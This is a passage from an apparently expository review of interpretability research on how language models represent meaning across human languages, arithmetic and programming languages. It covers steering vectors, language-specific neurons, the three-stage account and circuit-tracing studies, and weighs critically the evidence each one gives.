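|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | none | – | 0.143 ± 0.022 | 7.35 | 0.861 |
| Spanish | negative | Spanish | 0.125 ± 0.034 | 10.54 | 0.842 |
| Spanish | negative | English | 0.139 ± 0.026 | 8.75 | 0.857 |
| Spanish | positive | Spanish | 0.175 ± 0.035 | 7.98 | 0.856 |
| Spanish | positive | English | 0.159 ± 0.026 | 7.35 | 0.859 |
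| Chinese | none | – | 0.178 ± 0.030 | 11.06 | 0.869 |
| Chinese | negative | Chinese | 0.152 ± 0.040 | 10.78 | 0.866 |
| Chinese | negative | English | 0.161 ± 0.029 | 11.36 | 0.864 |
| Chinese | positive | Chinese | 0.153 ± 0.034 | 11.12 | 0.870 |
| Chinese | positive | English | 0.179 ± 0.032 | 10.90 | 0.869 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that steering across languages is "consistently successful". The English vectors moved sentiment in the intended direction in all four cases, with little damage to fluency or relevance. But two of the four shifts, 0.004 and 0.001, are practically zero. The other two, 0.016 and 0.017, are only about 1.5 and 1.3 times their standard error, assuming the runs were independent. The Chinese vector for positive sentiment made the text more negative. These results therefore make it hard to tell how well either the English or the Chinese vectors work.

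In Llama-2, a clearer case, the English vector lowered the sentiment of Spanish text from 0.144 to 0.097, while the Spanish vector barely changed it (0.143). This is good evidence that a vector taken from English words can affect Spanish output, but it doesn't show how. The score would fall whether the vector made the model treat the subject of the text as bad or just made gloomy words more likely.

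### English vectors compared with others

Schut and colleagues tested whether vectors from some languages steer better than others. For each of 72 words, such as "animal", they wrote ten sentences and ten open-ended prompts in English, French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. They built a vector for each word by contrasting its sentences with sentences about its opposite, or with a general set if it had no opposite. They then steered the model with this vector and a second one for the desired output language. They counted steering as successful if the model's sentence was coherent and contained the target word.

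Steering vectors from English generally worked best in all four models, even when the prompt and output were in another language. Schut and colleagues conclude that the representation space is centred on English rather than universal.

Another explanation is that the models represent words more accurately in English because they were trained on more English text. A vector built from ten Dutch sentences would then represent the same concept as the English vector, but with more error. The English vector would steer better even if the models' representation of the concept were not biased towards English. Dumas and colleagues found that averaging over languages improves translation, which fits this explanation because averaging reduces error.

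Schut and colleagues also found that vectors for the same word were fairly similar across languages, especially in the early middle layers. Adding a language vector made them more similar, so part of the remaining difference came from language. They take this as further evidence against a universal space, but we would also expect it if each state combines a shared concept with a language offset.

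The same combination could explain their experiment on capital cities. They blended the hidden states for "capital of Canada" and its Dutch equivalent, "hoofdstad van Canada", in varying proportions:

*αh*(Dutch) + (1 − *α*)*h*(English)

If both states contain the concept "Ottawa" plus a language part, the blend should produce the right answer, as averaged states did in Dumas and colleagues' experiments. As this predicts, accuracy on blended states was generally between the accuracies for the two languages. The models mostly answered in English, which may reflect a default output language rather than the language of the concept.

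Schut and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues' results as support for the claim that English vectors work as well as, or slightly better than, vectors in the text's own language. The Llama-2 result for negative Spanish text fits this claim. In Llama-3, however, vectors in the text's own language had the larger effect in three of four comparisons, though the differences are small.

### Grammar

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found that models share much of their handling of grammar across languages. The logit lens rarely finds English precursors for function words, which might suggest separate handling in each language. They trained classifiers to recognise grammatical properties such as number, gender and tense from the middle-layer states of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B in up to 23 languages. They then used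 sparse autoencoders to split the states into features and picked the 32 that most influenced each classifier.

For the same property, these sets of influential features overlapped by up to 50% across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages cut the classifiers' average accuracy in Llama-3 to 61%, which is close to chance. Removing only the quarter of those features that mattered in the most languages cut it to 64%, so that quarter accounted for most of the drop.

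These removals show what the classifiers relied on, which may differ from what the model uses. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore also set features to artificial values while the models translated, and report that this let them precisely change grammatical properties of the translation. They suggest that the representation the models share across languages consists of concepts rather than English words, though these concepts are probably biased towards English. This is compatible with the logit-lens results on function words, because languages can share a feature for "plural" even if it isn't close to any English word.

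#### Agreement, pronouns and missing objects

*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* tested the model's own predictions more directly, in four models and fifteen languages. It covered three constructions:

- Number agreement: "The man near the cabinet" requires "is", and "The men near the cabinet" requires "are".
- Pronoun gender: "James lied because" leads to "he", and "Mary lied because" leads to "she".
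- Filler-gap dependencies: in "I know what she saw", the word "what" already supplies the object of "saw", so the sentence can end there. "I know that she saw" still needs an object.

The researchers trained a direction *a*, with a length of 1, that separates the two versions of a construction. They then replaced only the part of one sentence's state *b* that lies along this direction with the corresponding part of the other sentence's state *s*:

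*b* ← *b* + (*s*·*a* − *b*·*a*)*a*

For example, if *a* is (1, 0), *b* is (3, 1) and *s* is (−2, 5), the new state is (−2, 1), with the first coordinate from *s* and the second from *b*. If *a* represents grammatical number, this should change the prediction from "is" to "are". To test transfer, the researchers took a direction trained on English, for instance, applied it to Italian sentences, and checked whether the prediction moved from "è" to "sono".

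The directions transferred to other languages in all four models, significantly more than to unrelated constructions or to arbitrary pairs of words such as "dog" and "run". For all three constructions, transfer was weakest between languages with dissimilar grammar. Belonging to the same language family helped less consistently, with a significant advantage at some sentence positions for agreement and pronouns but at none for filler-gap dependencies.

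The sentences had nearly the same wording in every language, so a direction could represent the word pair "is" and "are" and its translations rather than grammatical number. The researchers tested this with new verb forms such as "has" and "have", and number agreement still transferred significantly better than the controls. Filler-gap dependencies showed the same trend, but most of these results were not significant, so the evidence for an abstract mechanism is weaker there.

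A trained direction could also work through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Transfer makes this less likely, because a direction trained on English would be unlikely to work in Bulgarian by accident. But the number and filler-gap tests included only Indo-European languages. Chinese, Japanese and Korean appeared only in the pronoun test, so the study provides little evidence about languages with very different grammars.

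### Adding and removing "not"

Negation is a more demanding test than sentiment, because steering should reverse the meaning of a sentence without changing the rest of it. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, studied negation in six models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They built separate vectors for English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese by averaging the difference in hidden states between 150 negative sentences and their positive counterparts, such as "We will not finish the chapter tonight" and "We will finish the chapter tonight".

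The models then translated new sentences. Adding the vector at every word of the source sentence should insert a negation, and subtracting it should remove one. A translation counted as a success only if its polarity changed, its content was otherwise the same, and it was in the right language and not garbled. Adding or subtracting random vectors almost never produced a success.

The English vector added negation in 48–100% of cases and removed it in 77–99%, depending on the model and the language of the source sentence. Averaged over all transfers between different languages, success rates were 80–95% for both adding and removing negation, depending on the model. Vectors built from English also succeeded at least 86% of the time on Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian in the three models tested.

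The vectors seem to represent more than the word "not". The models translated 44 negative Chinese sentences into sentences with no explicit negation, using words like "unwilling" instead. Subtracting the vector reversed the meaning in 68% of these cases, for example by turning "unwilling to" into "want to". A vector that captured only a general association with gloomy or negative words would probably not reverse the meaning while preserving the rest of the sentence.

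Steering worked much less well for some language pairs. The French vector added negation to only 45–81% of Vietnamese sentences, depending on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, it removed negation from 43% of English sentences, 61% of Vietnamese and 49% of Chinese, compared with 91%, 75% and 96% for those languages' own vectors. French word order may be partly responsible. For some tests, Nguyen and colleagues took their vectors from the model's state at the verb. French negation puts "ne" before the verb and "pas" after it, so that state can't contain information about the "pas".

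#### One feature for negation

Nguyen and colleagues also found individual autoencoder features that control negation across languages. In Gemma-3-4B, one feature added or removed negation in at least 91% of sentences in each of the four main languages. The best feature in Llama-3.1-8B removed negation from only 57% of Vietnamese sentences, perhaps because the feature is active less often in Vietnamese.

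Brinkmann and colleagues had found little overlap between languages in the features for negation, but the two results are compatible. If two languages share one of their top 32 features, the overlap is 1/63, or 1.6%, yet that one feature may be enough to control negation in both. Conversely, Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that most features active in several languages do not transfer causally between them.

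The negation results support the claim that models causally use a shared representation more strongly than the sentiment results do, because the effects are large and specific. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a study that found a refusal-related direction that transfers between languages. None of these results requires English to be the intermediate language. French, Vietnamese and Chinese vectors also worked across languages, as one would expect if the languages share a representation of negation that is not specific to any of them.

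The experiment doesn't compare English fairly with the other languages, however, because Nguyen and colleagues chose the layer that worked best for English and used it for every language. If the English vectors had worked best, the choice of layer could have been the reason. They also had the models translate French, Vietnamese and Chinese sentences into English, but English sentences into Vietnamese. Changing the target language made little difference to the vectors or the results, so English output probably doesn't explain the transfer.

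## Language-specific neurons and the three-stage account

The steering results suggest that a model's middle layers represent some properties the same way across languages. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a three-stage account in which the first layers interpret the input, the middle layers solve the task, and the last layers generate the answer.

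They defend a strong version of the three-stage account, in which the model translates into English and back. In the weak version, the middle layers use states that the languages share, which need not correspond to English. Both versions predict that the first and last layers are mainly language-specific, while the middle layers matter for all languages.

Zhao and colleagues first applied the logit lens to non-English questions. The decoded tokens were mostly non-English in the first layers, mostly English in the middle and mostly non-English at the end. This evidence has the same weaknesses as other logit-lens results, so they then identified the neurons used for each language and disabled them one stage at a time.

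### Two ways to find a language's neurons

Besides attention heads, each layer contains a feed-forward network. It computes thousands of numbers, called activations, from the hidden state at a position. Each activation *αᵢ* scales a fixed vector *vᵢ*, and the layer adds the results to the hidden state:

*h* ← *h* + *α*₁*v*₁ + *α*₂*v*₂ + …

An activation together with its vector is a neuron. Llama-2-70B has 2.29 million of them.

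Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, looked for neurons that are active mainly in one or two languages. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through each model and recorded *pₖ*, the share of tokens in language *k* for which a neuron's activation was above zero. They then divided each share by the sum of the shares over all languages, which gives *p′ₖ*, and computed the entropy:

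−Σ *p′ₖ* log *p′ₖ*

Suppose one neuron is active on 90% of Chinese tokens, 5% of English tokens and 5% of French tokens. Its entropy is 0.57 bits. Another neuron is active on 60% of the tokens in each language, so each *p′ₖ* is one third and the entropy is 1.58 bits, the maximum for three languages. Only the first neuron is a candidate for being specific to Chinese.

Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. Because entropy doesn't measure how often a neuron is active overall, they also required each neuron to be active on a large share of tokens in at least one language (51.5% in Llama-2-70B). The results depend heavily on these thresholds, as *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) warns. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a neuron shared by several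 languages still counts as language-specific if its entropy is low enough.

Zhao and colleagues measured a neuron's effect instead of its activity. They compared a layer's output with and without the neuron:

importance = ‖output without the neuron − output with it‖

In this definition, a neuron is any row or column of a parameter matrix, including those in the attention part of the layer. A neuron belongs to French if its importance exceeds a threshold for every French document in the sample. It can also be important for English, so a neuron that is important for every text would belong to every language.

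### Mostly in the first and last layers

The entropy method identifies about 23,000 language-specific neurons in Llama-2-70B. Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese have between 4,980 and 6,154 each, but English has only 836. Tang and colleagues suspect the dominant language needs fewer neurons of its own. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons are the same, perhaps because the two languages share many characters. However, *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) cites a finding that similar languages may share few neurons in BLOOM.

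Most language-specific neurons lie near the two ends of the network. The second layer contains about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 contain about 100 each, and the last four layers contain more than 1,000 each. The similarity between translations peaks where these neurons are rare. Both versions of the three-stage account predict these patterns.

The 7-billion-parameter BLOOM is an exception. Each language has fewer than 20 language-specific neurons in the first 20 of the model's 30 layers, and nearly all of its language-specific neurons are in the last few layers. Yet Wu and colleagues found that translations have similar hidden states in BLOOM's middle layers. BLOOM can apparently map translations to similar states without many language-specific neurons in its early layers, unless the entropy method misses them.

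### What happens when they are off

Tang and colleagues set the neurons' activations to zero and measured how well the model predicted text in each language. Predictions worsened mainly in the language whose neurons they had disabled. They also had Llama-2-70B answer open-ended questions, which GPT-4 graded from 1 to 10:

| Neurons disabled | Chinese | Japanese | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
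| none | 4.30 | 2.86 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| random | 4.18 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 2.31 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 1.84 | 3.69 | 3.07 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.76 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

Performance in each language drops most when its own neurons are disabled, but disabling another language's neurons can also harm it. Disabling the Spanish neurons harms French almost as much as disabling the French ones, and even disabling the Chinese neurons harms French somewhat.

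The damage may affect how the model writes more than the content. In one example, Tang and colleagues disabled the neurons for Simplified Chinese and asked the model to describe reaching the summit of Everest. It still described a climber's excitement, but in a mixture of Traditional Chinese characters and English. When they instead raised the Indonesian neurons to their average activation for Indonesian text, the share of Indonesian questions that the model answered in Indonesian rose from 40% to 99%.

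*LangFIR* (2026) found a similar pattern with autoencoder features. Removing two features per language from Llama 3.1 8B made predictions substantially worse only in that language, and the effect was generally larger in later layers. English was again an exception, since removing its features changed almost nothing at most layers.

Zhao and colleagues report the largest effect. They disabled about 0.13% of the neurons in Vicuna, a chat model based on Llama-2, and its average score for summaries in four languages fell from 26.6 to 0.37. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons made no difference. But they measured each summary score only in the language whose neurons they had disabled, so the drop could reflect general damage to the model.

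Their tests of the three stages used English as a control. They disabled the German, Chinese or Spanish neurons in one stage at a time and measured accuracy on reading comprehension, in percent, both in that language and in English:

| Stage disabled | Vicuna, English | Vicuna, other languages | Mistral, English | Mistral, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 57.5 | 53.9 | 57.1 | 55.6 |
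| first layers | 56.5 | 46.0 | 56.2 | 48.3 |
| middle layers | 40.9 | 38.6 | 53.2 | 47.0 |
| last layers | 57.9 | 52.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 |

Disabling the neurons in the first layers lowered accuracy mostly in their own language. Disabling those in the middle layers also lowered accuracy in English, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that the model relies on English there. But accuracy in English would fall just as much if the middle layers used language-neutral states that English questions also depend on. The result therefore supports the three stages but doesn't favour the strong version over the weak one.

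The boundary between the stages is also less certain than the table suggests. Zhao and colleagues chose it by testing which boundary lowered Chinese accuracy most and English accuracy least on the same reading task. Disabling the neurons in Vicuna's first eight layers lowered Chinese accuracy by 10.6 points, while disabling those in the first six lowered it by only 0.4. The Chinese result therefore partly reflects that choice, but German and Spanish accuracy, which were not used to choose the boundary, still fell by 9.6 and 3.2 points.

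Zhao and colleagues further propose that, in the middle layers, attention carries out reasoning in English while the feed-forward networks supply knowledge learned in many languages. The evidence for the claim about feed-forward networks is thin. Disabling their neurons in the middle layers lowered Vicuna's accuracy on non-English knowledge questions by only two percentage points, from 39.5% to 37.5%.

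### Limits of disabling neurons

Disabling a neuron can show that a model relies on it for Vietnamese, if the model then gets worse at the language. The neuron's activity alone can't show this. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, disabled the Vietnamese neurons that the entropy method finds in Llama-2-7B, and accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test went from 37.2% to 38.3%. When they instead chose neurons by their estimated contribution to the model's output, disabling them lowered accuracy to 22.3%.

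The same neurons also lowered accuracy on an English exam from 45.8% to 35.2% and on a Chinese one from 34.7% to 28.2%. All three tests have four answer options, so guessing gives 25%. The model therefore lost all of its above-chance accuracy in Vietnamese, about two thirds in Chinese and about half in English. Le and Li describe such neurons as "language-selective but non-exclusive". Their method also failed for Chinese, where the neurons it chose did less damage than random ones.

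Other studies find larger effects from language-specific neurons. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) reports that disabling a language's neurons raised the model's loss in that language by 1.82 to 3.37 nats, which multiplies perplexity by 6 to 29. The studies probably disagree partly because they select neurons differently. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compared the full range of each neuron's activations, including negative values, not just whether they were above zero. Disabling the neurons it found did up to 4.9 times as much damage to the target language per neuron.

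The effect of disabling a language's neurons also depends on the task. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, found that setting these neurons to zero raised perplexity in Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo but barely changed accuracy on XNLI, which tests whether one sentence entails another. In Llama 3.1, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 79.8% in Vietnamese and from 75.0% to 74.4% in Hindi. Question answering suffered much more, with the share of exactly correct answers falling from 41% to 32% in Vietnamese, from 38% to 23% in Hindi and from 56% to 33% in Chinese. These drops contradict the paper's conclusion that zeroing the neurons does not significantly degrade task performance. The tasks may differ because XNLI requires only a label, while question answering requires text in the target language.

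Mondal and colleagues mainly tested whether these neurons could improve transfer. They trained the models on a task in English and tested them in another language, with that language's neurons set to various typical activations. They also tried fine-tuning only the language-specific neurons. Neither approach helped consistently, and the gains on XNLI were below one point. This is evidence against the claim in Tang and colleagues' subtitle that such neurons are "the key to multilingual capabilities". The results don't count against a shared space, because if a skill learned in English reaches Hindi through shared states, there is no obvious reason why making the Hindi neurons more active would help.

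Zhao and colleagues did improve performance by fine-tuning language-specific neurons, gaining an average of 3.6 points in widely used languages. But they trained on 400 documents in each target language, whereas Mondal and colleagues used no task data in the target language.

A large drop in performance can also have causes unrelated to language. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) recommends varying the number of disabled parameters and comparing interventions that do equal damage to the model overall. Zero is also not necessarily a neutral value. If a neuron's activation is normally about 0.8 in every language, setting it to zero gives later layers an unusual input, which may itself cause errors. The absence of an effect doesn't prove that a neuron is irrelevant either, because another part of the model may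 be able to do the same job, as with the attention heads that Feucht and colleagues removed.

### Neurons that serve several languages

Some of the researchers behind the strong version later moved towards the weak one. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, looked for important neurons in 20 models and six languages. They called a neuron shared if it was important in all six languages, and exclusive if it was important in at least one but not all. Shared neurons made up roughly 0.3% of the total, as did the exclusive neurons of any one language.

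In older models such as Llama-1-7B, disabling the shared neurons did about as much damage as disabling the exclusive ones. In the newer Qwen2.5 models, disabling the shared neurons raised perplexity in every language, often by several orders of magnitude more than disabling the exclusive ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that newer models reason in a space that belongs to no particular language. Their result shows that the languages depend on common components, but those components might do something more basic than represent meaning, such as keeping hidden states at a workable scale.

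*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* proposes a more specific role for some neurons, which is to move states into and out of the shared region. Its authors, Hinata Tezuka and Naoya Inoue, estimated the centre *C* of that region by averaging the states of English sentences and their translations. They then scored each neuron by how much closer it brings a state *h* to the centre, averaged over many sentences:

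score = average of [sim(*h* + *αv*, *C*) − sim(*h*, *C*)]

For example, if *C* is (4, 3) and *h* is (3, 4), their cosine similarity is 0.96. A neuron that adds (1, −1) to *h* moves it to (4, 3), which raises the similarity to 1, so the neuron scores 0.04 for that sentence. Tezuka and Inoue searched layers 1–20 for these "inward" neurons and layers 21–32 for "outward" neurons, which move states towards the centre of a particular language.

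Disabling the top 1,000 inward neurons in Llama-3-8B, 0.2% of the total, sharply reduced the difference in similarity between pairs of translations and pairs of unrelated sentences. Disabling random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. This is good evidence that a small group of neurons helps align languages by meaning.

They then tested whether the model needs this alignment to answer factual questions. For questions it had originally answered reasonably well, they scored the word overlap between its answers and the correct ones, with 1 being a perfect match. The score fell from 0.64 to 0.15 in Italian and from 0.64 to 0.23 in Dutch, but only from 0.66 to 0.51 in Japanese and from 0.64 to 0.58 in Korean. The same intervention on random neurons changed the score by at most 0.04.

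Turning off the inward neurons hurt answers in Italian and Dutch more than in Japanese and Korean. This is surprising because Japanese and Korean start further from English and kept less of their alignment when the neurons were off. The model may rely less on the shared region for Japanese and Korean, whose states never fully converge with the English ones, or the neurons disabled for Italian and Dutch may also serve other functions. The large drops in Italian and Dutch are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear that the model uses the shared region to produce its answers.

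Inward neurons are mostly not language-specific, except in Japanese, while outward neurons are more language-specific. Dutch and Italian share an especially large proportion of their inward neurons, with 75% overlap. This pattern makes sense if the representations of many languages move into the same region and then out to different ones. It may also explain why BLOOM has so few language-specific neurons in its early layers, since the entropy method would miss inward neurons that many languages share.

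### The opposite of "small" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Swapping representations, as in activation patching, gives more specific evidence than disabling them. Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in a 2025 study published in its Transformer Circuits Thread. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese and traced which internal features led to the answer.

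The study found largely the same features for "small" and for "find the opposite" in all three languages. Separate features tracked the language of the prompt, using cues such as the opening quotation mark. Other features then combined the two kinds of information to produce a word meaning "large" in that language.

The researchers changed each part separately. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", again from an English prompt, it gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

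These swaps are strong evidence that the model can use the same representations in several languages, but they don't show the whole mechanism. The synonym swap put the model in an unnatural state because it required features at six times their normal strength. The step from "opposite of small" to "large" also depends on what the attention heads attend to, which the tracing method can't explain. The circuits also differed between languages. Of 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified circuit for each language.

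To test whether languages share features beyond this example, the researchers compared paragraphs on many topics with their translations. For each layer, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. This overlap was highest in the middle layers. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages.

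The shared features for "large" were still linked more directly to the English word than to its French and Chinese equivalents, which depended more on language-specific features near the output. The researchers describe English as the model's default output language, much as Lasnier and colleagues do for Gemma 3. This supports the weak version of the three-stage account and suggests why the logit lens so often shows English words. The lens skips the later layers, where the model would add the features that turn "large" into French or Chinese.

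## Arithmetic, code and formal meaning

The semantic hub hypothesis also covers inputs such as sums and computer programs. These have exact meanings, so it is easy to check whether two of them are equivalent. Wu and colleagues looked for sharing and anchoring in arithmetic, Python and logical notation.

### Sums in digits and in words

Wu and colleagues wrote simple sums and products both in digits ("5+3") and in English ("five plus three"), and compared the hidden states of every pair. Exact translations had similar states, most clearly in the early middle layers. This alone is weak evidence of a shared representation space, because the vectors for "5" and "five" are already close before the model processes them.

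They therefore also compared expressions with different numbers but the same value, such as "5+3" and "two plus six". These 13,293 pairs were more similar than the 1.2 million pairs with different values. However, the second number in each expression was always a single digit, so sums of equal value often start with similar numbers. For example, "57+3" and "fifty-two plus eight" both equal 60 and both start in the fifties, which is rarely true of a random pair. A stricter test would compare equal-value pairs with near misses, such as "57+3" and "fifty-two plus nine".

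One test of anchoring in English gave Llama-3 unfinished equations such as "8=5+" and compared the logit-lens probabilities of "3" and "three". The two were about equally likely until around layer 25, after which the numeral dominated. With Chinese text, the English word was clearly more likely than the Chinese one in the middle layers, so the arithmetic result is weaker evidence of anchoring.

Models also struggle to relate numbers written in different ways. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy drops substantially when the same arithmetic is written in a less common script or format. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) found that probes can read a number's size from a model's hidden states, yet the models compare numbers in different notations only slightly better than chance.

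### Adding by rotation

Some research on how models add has found a mechanism that looks nothing like number words. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models adding numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the hidden state for a number *a* roughly follows a helix, which combines a straight line with circles:

*h*(*a*) ≈ *C* · [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), …]

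The list contains a cosine and a sine for each of four periods *T* (2, 5, 10 and 100), and the matrix *C* turns the list's nine numbers into a full hidden state. Each period works like a clock dial. On the dial with ten positions, 37 is at 7 and 45 is at 5. Adding their angles gives 12, a full turn plus 2, so the answer ends in 2. On the dial with 100 positions, the angles add up to 82. The dials with fewer positions add precision, because neighbouring numbers are 36° apart on the ten-position dial but only 3.6° apart on the 100-position dial.

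In GPT-J, one of the three models, attention heads copy the helices for both numbers to the last position. Feed-forward networks in layers 14–18 then build a helix for the answer, and later layers turn it into a token. To test whether the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's hidden state. Inserting the full state for the right number raised the correct answer's score by 8.34. Inserting only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, while a polynomial with as many terms raised it by 3.09.

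They could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, and the answer's helix had a weaker effect in Llama-3.1-8B. Other researchers describe the geometry differently. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) found a separate circle for each digit. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) argues that a compressed scale of magnitude matters more than digits. None of these accounts gives English words a role in the calculation.

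Numerals and number words could still share a helical representation. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether Llama-3 models use the same neurons for a problem written in symbols, in Python or as a word problem. For each format, they found the neurons in the later layers that contributed most to correct answers, and a small core was common to all three. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, they copied the core neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. In Llama-3-8B, this corrected more than 97% of errors in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication, while copying activations from random neurons corrected almost none.

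However, a simple classifier can already read the answer from the model's hidden state at layer 19, so the copied neurons may only pass on an answer the model has already computed. The experiment shows that the formats share a late stage, but the model may still reach it by different calculations for different formats. Only 30.6% of the shared neurons responded to exactly the same kinds of numerical pattern in all three formats, although partial overlap was higher.

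The formats also differ greatly in difficulty. These are the multiplication accuracies that Naganna and colleagues report:

| Model | Symbols | Python | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |

Word problems require extra comprehension, so the comparison with English isn't entirely fair. But symbols and Python have no story to interpret, and the large gap between them shows that a model can do the same arithmetic better in one format than in another.

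### English words inside Python

For code, Wu and colleagues tested only anchoring, because a Python function and its English description match too loosely for the sharing test. They first looked at 6,923 commas inside Python lists. After these commas, Llama-2's middle layers favoured "and" over the token that actually came next, as if the model were continuing an English list. The layers also favoured "and" over "or" and "not". But "and" follows commas in English more often than either of those words, so it would be useful to know whether the layers also favour it after commas outside lists.

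The second test used function calls. Python's "range" function has arguments named "start" and "end", but a call such as "range(0, 10)" contains only their values. For 540 arguments, Llama-2's hidden states were closer to the argument's name through the early and middle layers, and closer to its value only in the final ones. This suggests that the model represents an argument's role before its value. The result is less clear evidence of anchoring in English, because argument names are also part of the code, and if a program defines its own function, the model has already read them in the definition.

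*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* applied the logit lens to two Llama-based models translating between seven programming languages. In one example outside the main test, CodeLlama translated a loop from Java to Rust, where two dots mark a range of numbers. Before the dots appeared, the lens showed words such as "range", "until" and "interval". In the main test, English words had the highest total probability in the second half of the layers, followed by programming keywords. The input language had little influence, as in Wendler and colleagues' translation tests. But the study counted any English word, relevant or not, and many keywords, such as "for" and "return", are also English words.

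The study also found that C# programs were the best match overall for their equivalents in other programming languages. The equivalent programs used the same variable names, which made them easier to match. When the researchers disabled neurons specific to English, performance on code barely changed, but it may still depend on neurons that English and code share.

### One program in several languages

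Sharing between programming languages seems to vary by model. *What, Where, and How* (2026) looked for neurons that respond to equivalent constructs in Python and Rust, such as loops and return statements. A DeepSeek model shared 1.94 times as much between the languages as a Qwen model, which barely shared any neurons for function definitions.

Skills don't always transfer between programming languages either. In *Parallel-SFT*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1 on programming problems in one language and tested it in Go, PHP or Ruby. The training helped little and sometimes made performance worse. They suggest the training data contains too few equivalent programs, since people rarely write the same program in several languages. When they first fine-tuned the model on the same problems solved in eight other languages, later training transferred better. Equivalent programs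 in Go, PHP and Ruby also became more similar in the middle layers, even though the fine-tuning included none of the three.

The best evidence that models use a shared representation of programs comes from newer models. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (Christensen, Ray and colleagues, 2026), each prompt described a function, named a programming language and ended with the same fixed text. The researchers then stopped the model from looking back at the description, so that it had to rely on what it had stored at the fixed text. To change the function from adding a number's digits to multiplying them, they computed

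edit = average over languages of [state("multiply") − state("add")]

The researchers computed each edit without prompts for the target language, so an edit to a Java program came only from prompts for other languages. These edits generally had most of the effect of edits computed within the target language. Programs had to pass six unit tests to count as correct. The method worked in two Gemma 4 models, Qwen3.6-27B and RWKV-7, but not in Pythia-6.9B, an older model with little training on code. The researchers could also add separate edits for the function and the language to a prompt that specified neither.

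The main experiment covered only four functions and described each in the same words for every language, so the edits might represent an English request rather than a program. In another experiment, Christensen and colleagues showed the model a single example program instead of a description and copied the resulting state into a prompt for another language. The model often wrote a correct program there too, which largely answers this objection. Traces of the source language can remain, however. When they used Haskell prompts to make a Java program use iteration instead of recursion, the result was Java in a Haskell style.

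### Who did what to whom

Logical notation makes the roles in a sentence explicit. The formula for "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" marks Eleanor as the agent (the one who acts), Evelyn as the recipient and the cake as the theme (the thing sold). Wu and colleagues found that a sentence's hidden state is more similar to the hidden state of its own formula than to those of other formulas.

A sentence and its formula share names and other words, so their similarity might not reflect their meaning. As a control, Wu and colleagues swapped the two names in 2,233 formulas, so that Evelyn sold Eleanor the cake instead of the reverse. The correct formula was still more similar to the sentence than the swapped one, even after they shuffled the order of the formula's parts. In BLOOM, though, the correct formula was the closer match only slightly more often than chance.

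They also applied the logit lens just before a name and compared the probabilities of "agent", "recipient" and "theme". Llama-3 nearly always gave "agent" the highest probability. The correct role ranked highest only after they subtracted each word's average probability. Llama-2 didn't show the pattern.

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, found that grammar affects hidden states more than these roles do. They compared "The lawyer saved the author" with two other sentences:

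- "The author was saved by the lawyer" has the same meaning but a different grammatical structure.
- "The author saved the lawyer" has the same structure but the opposite meaning.

In all four models tested, including Llama 2, the sentence with the opposite meaning was more similar to the original, whereas people judged the sentence with the same meaning to be more similar.

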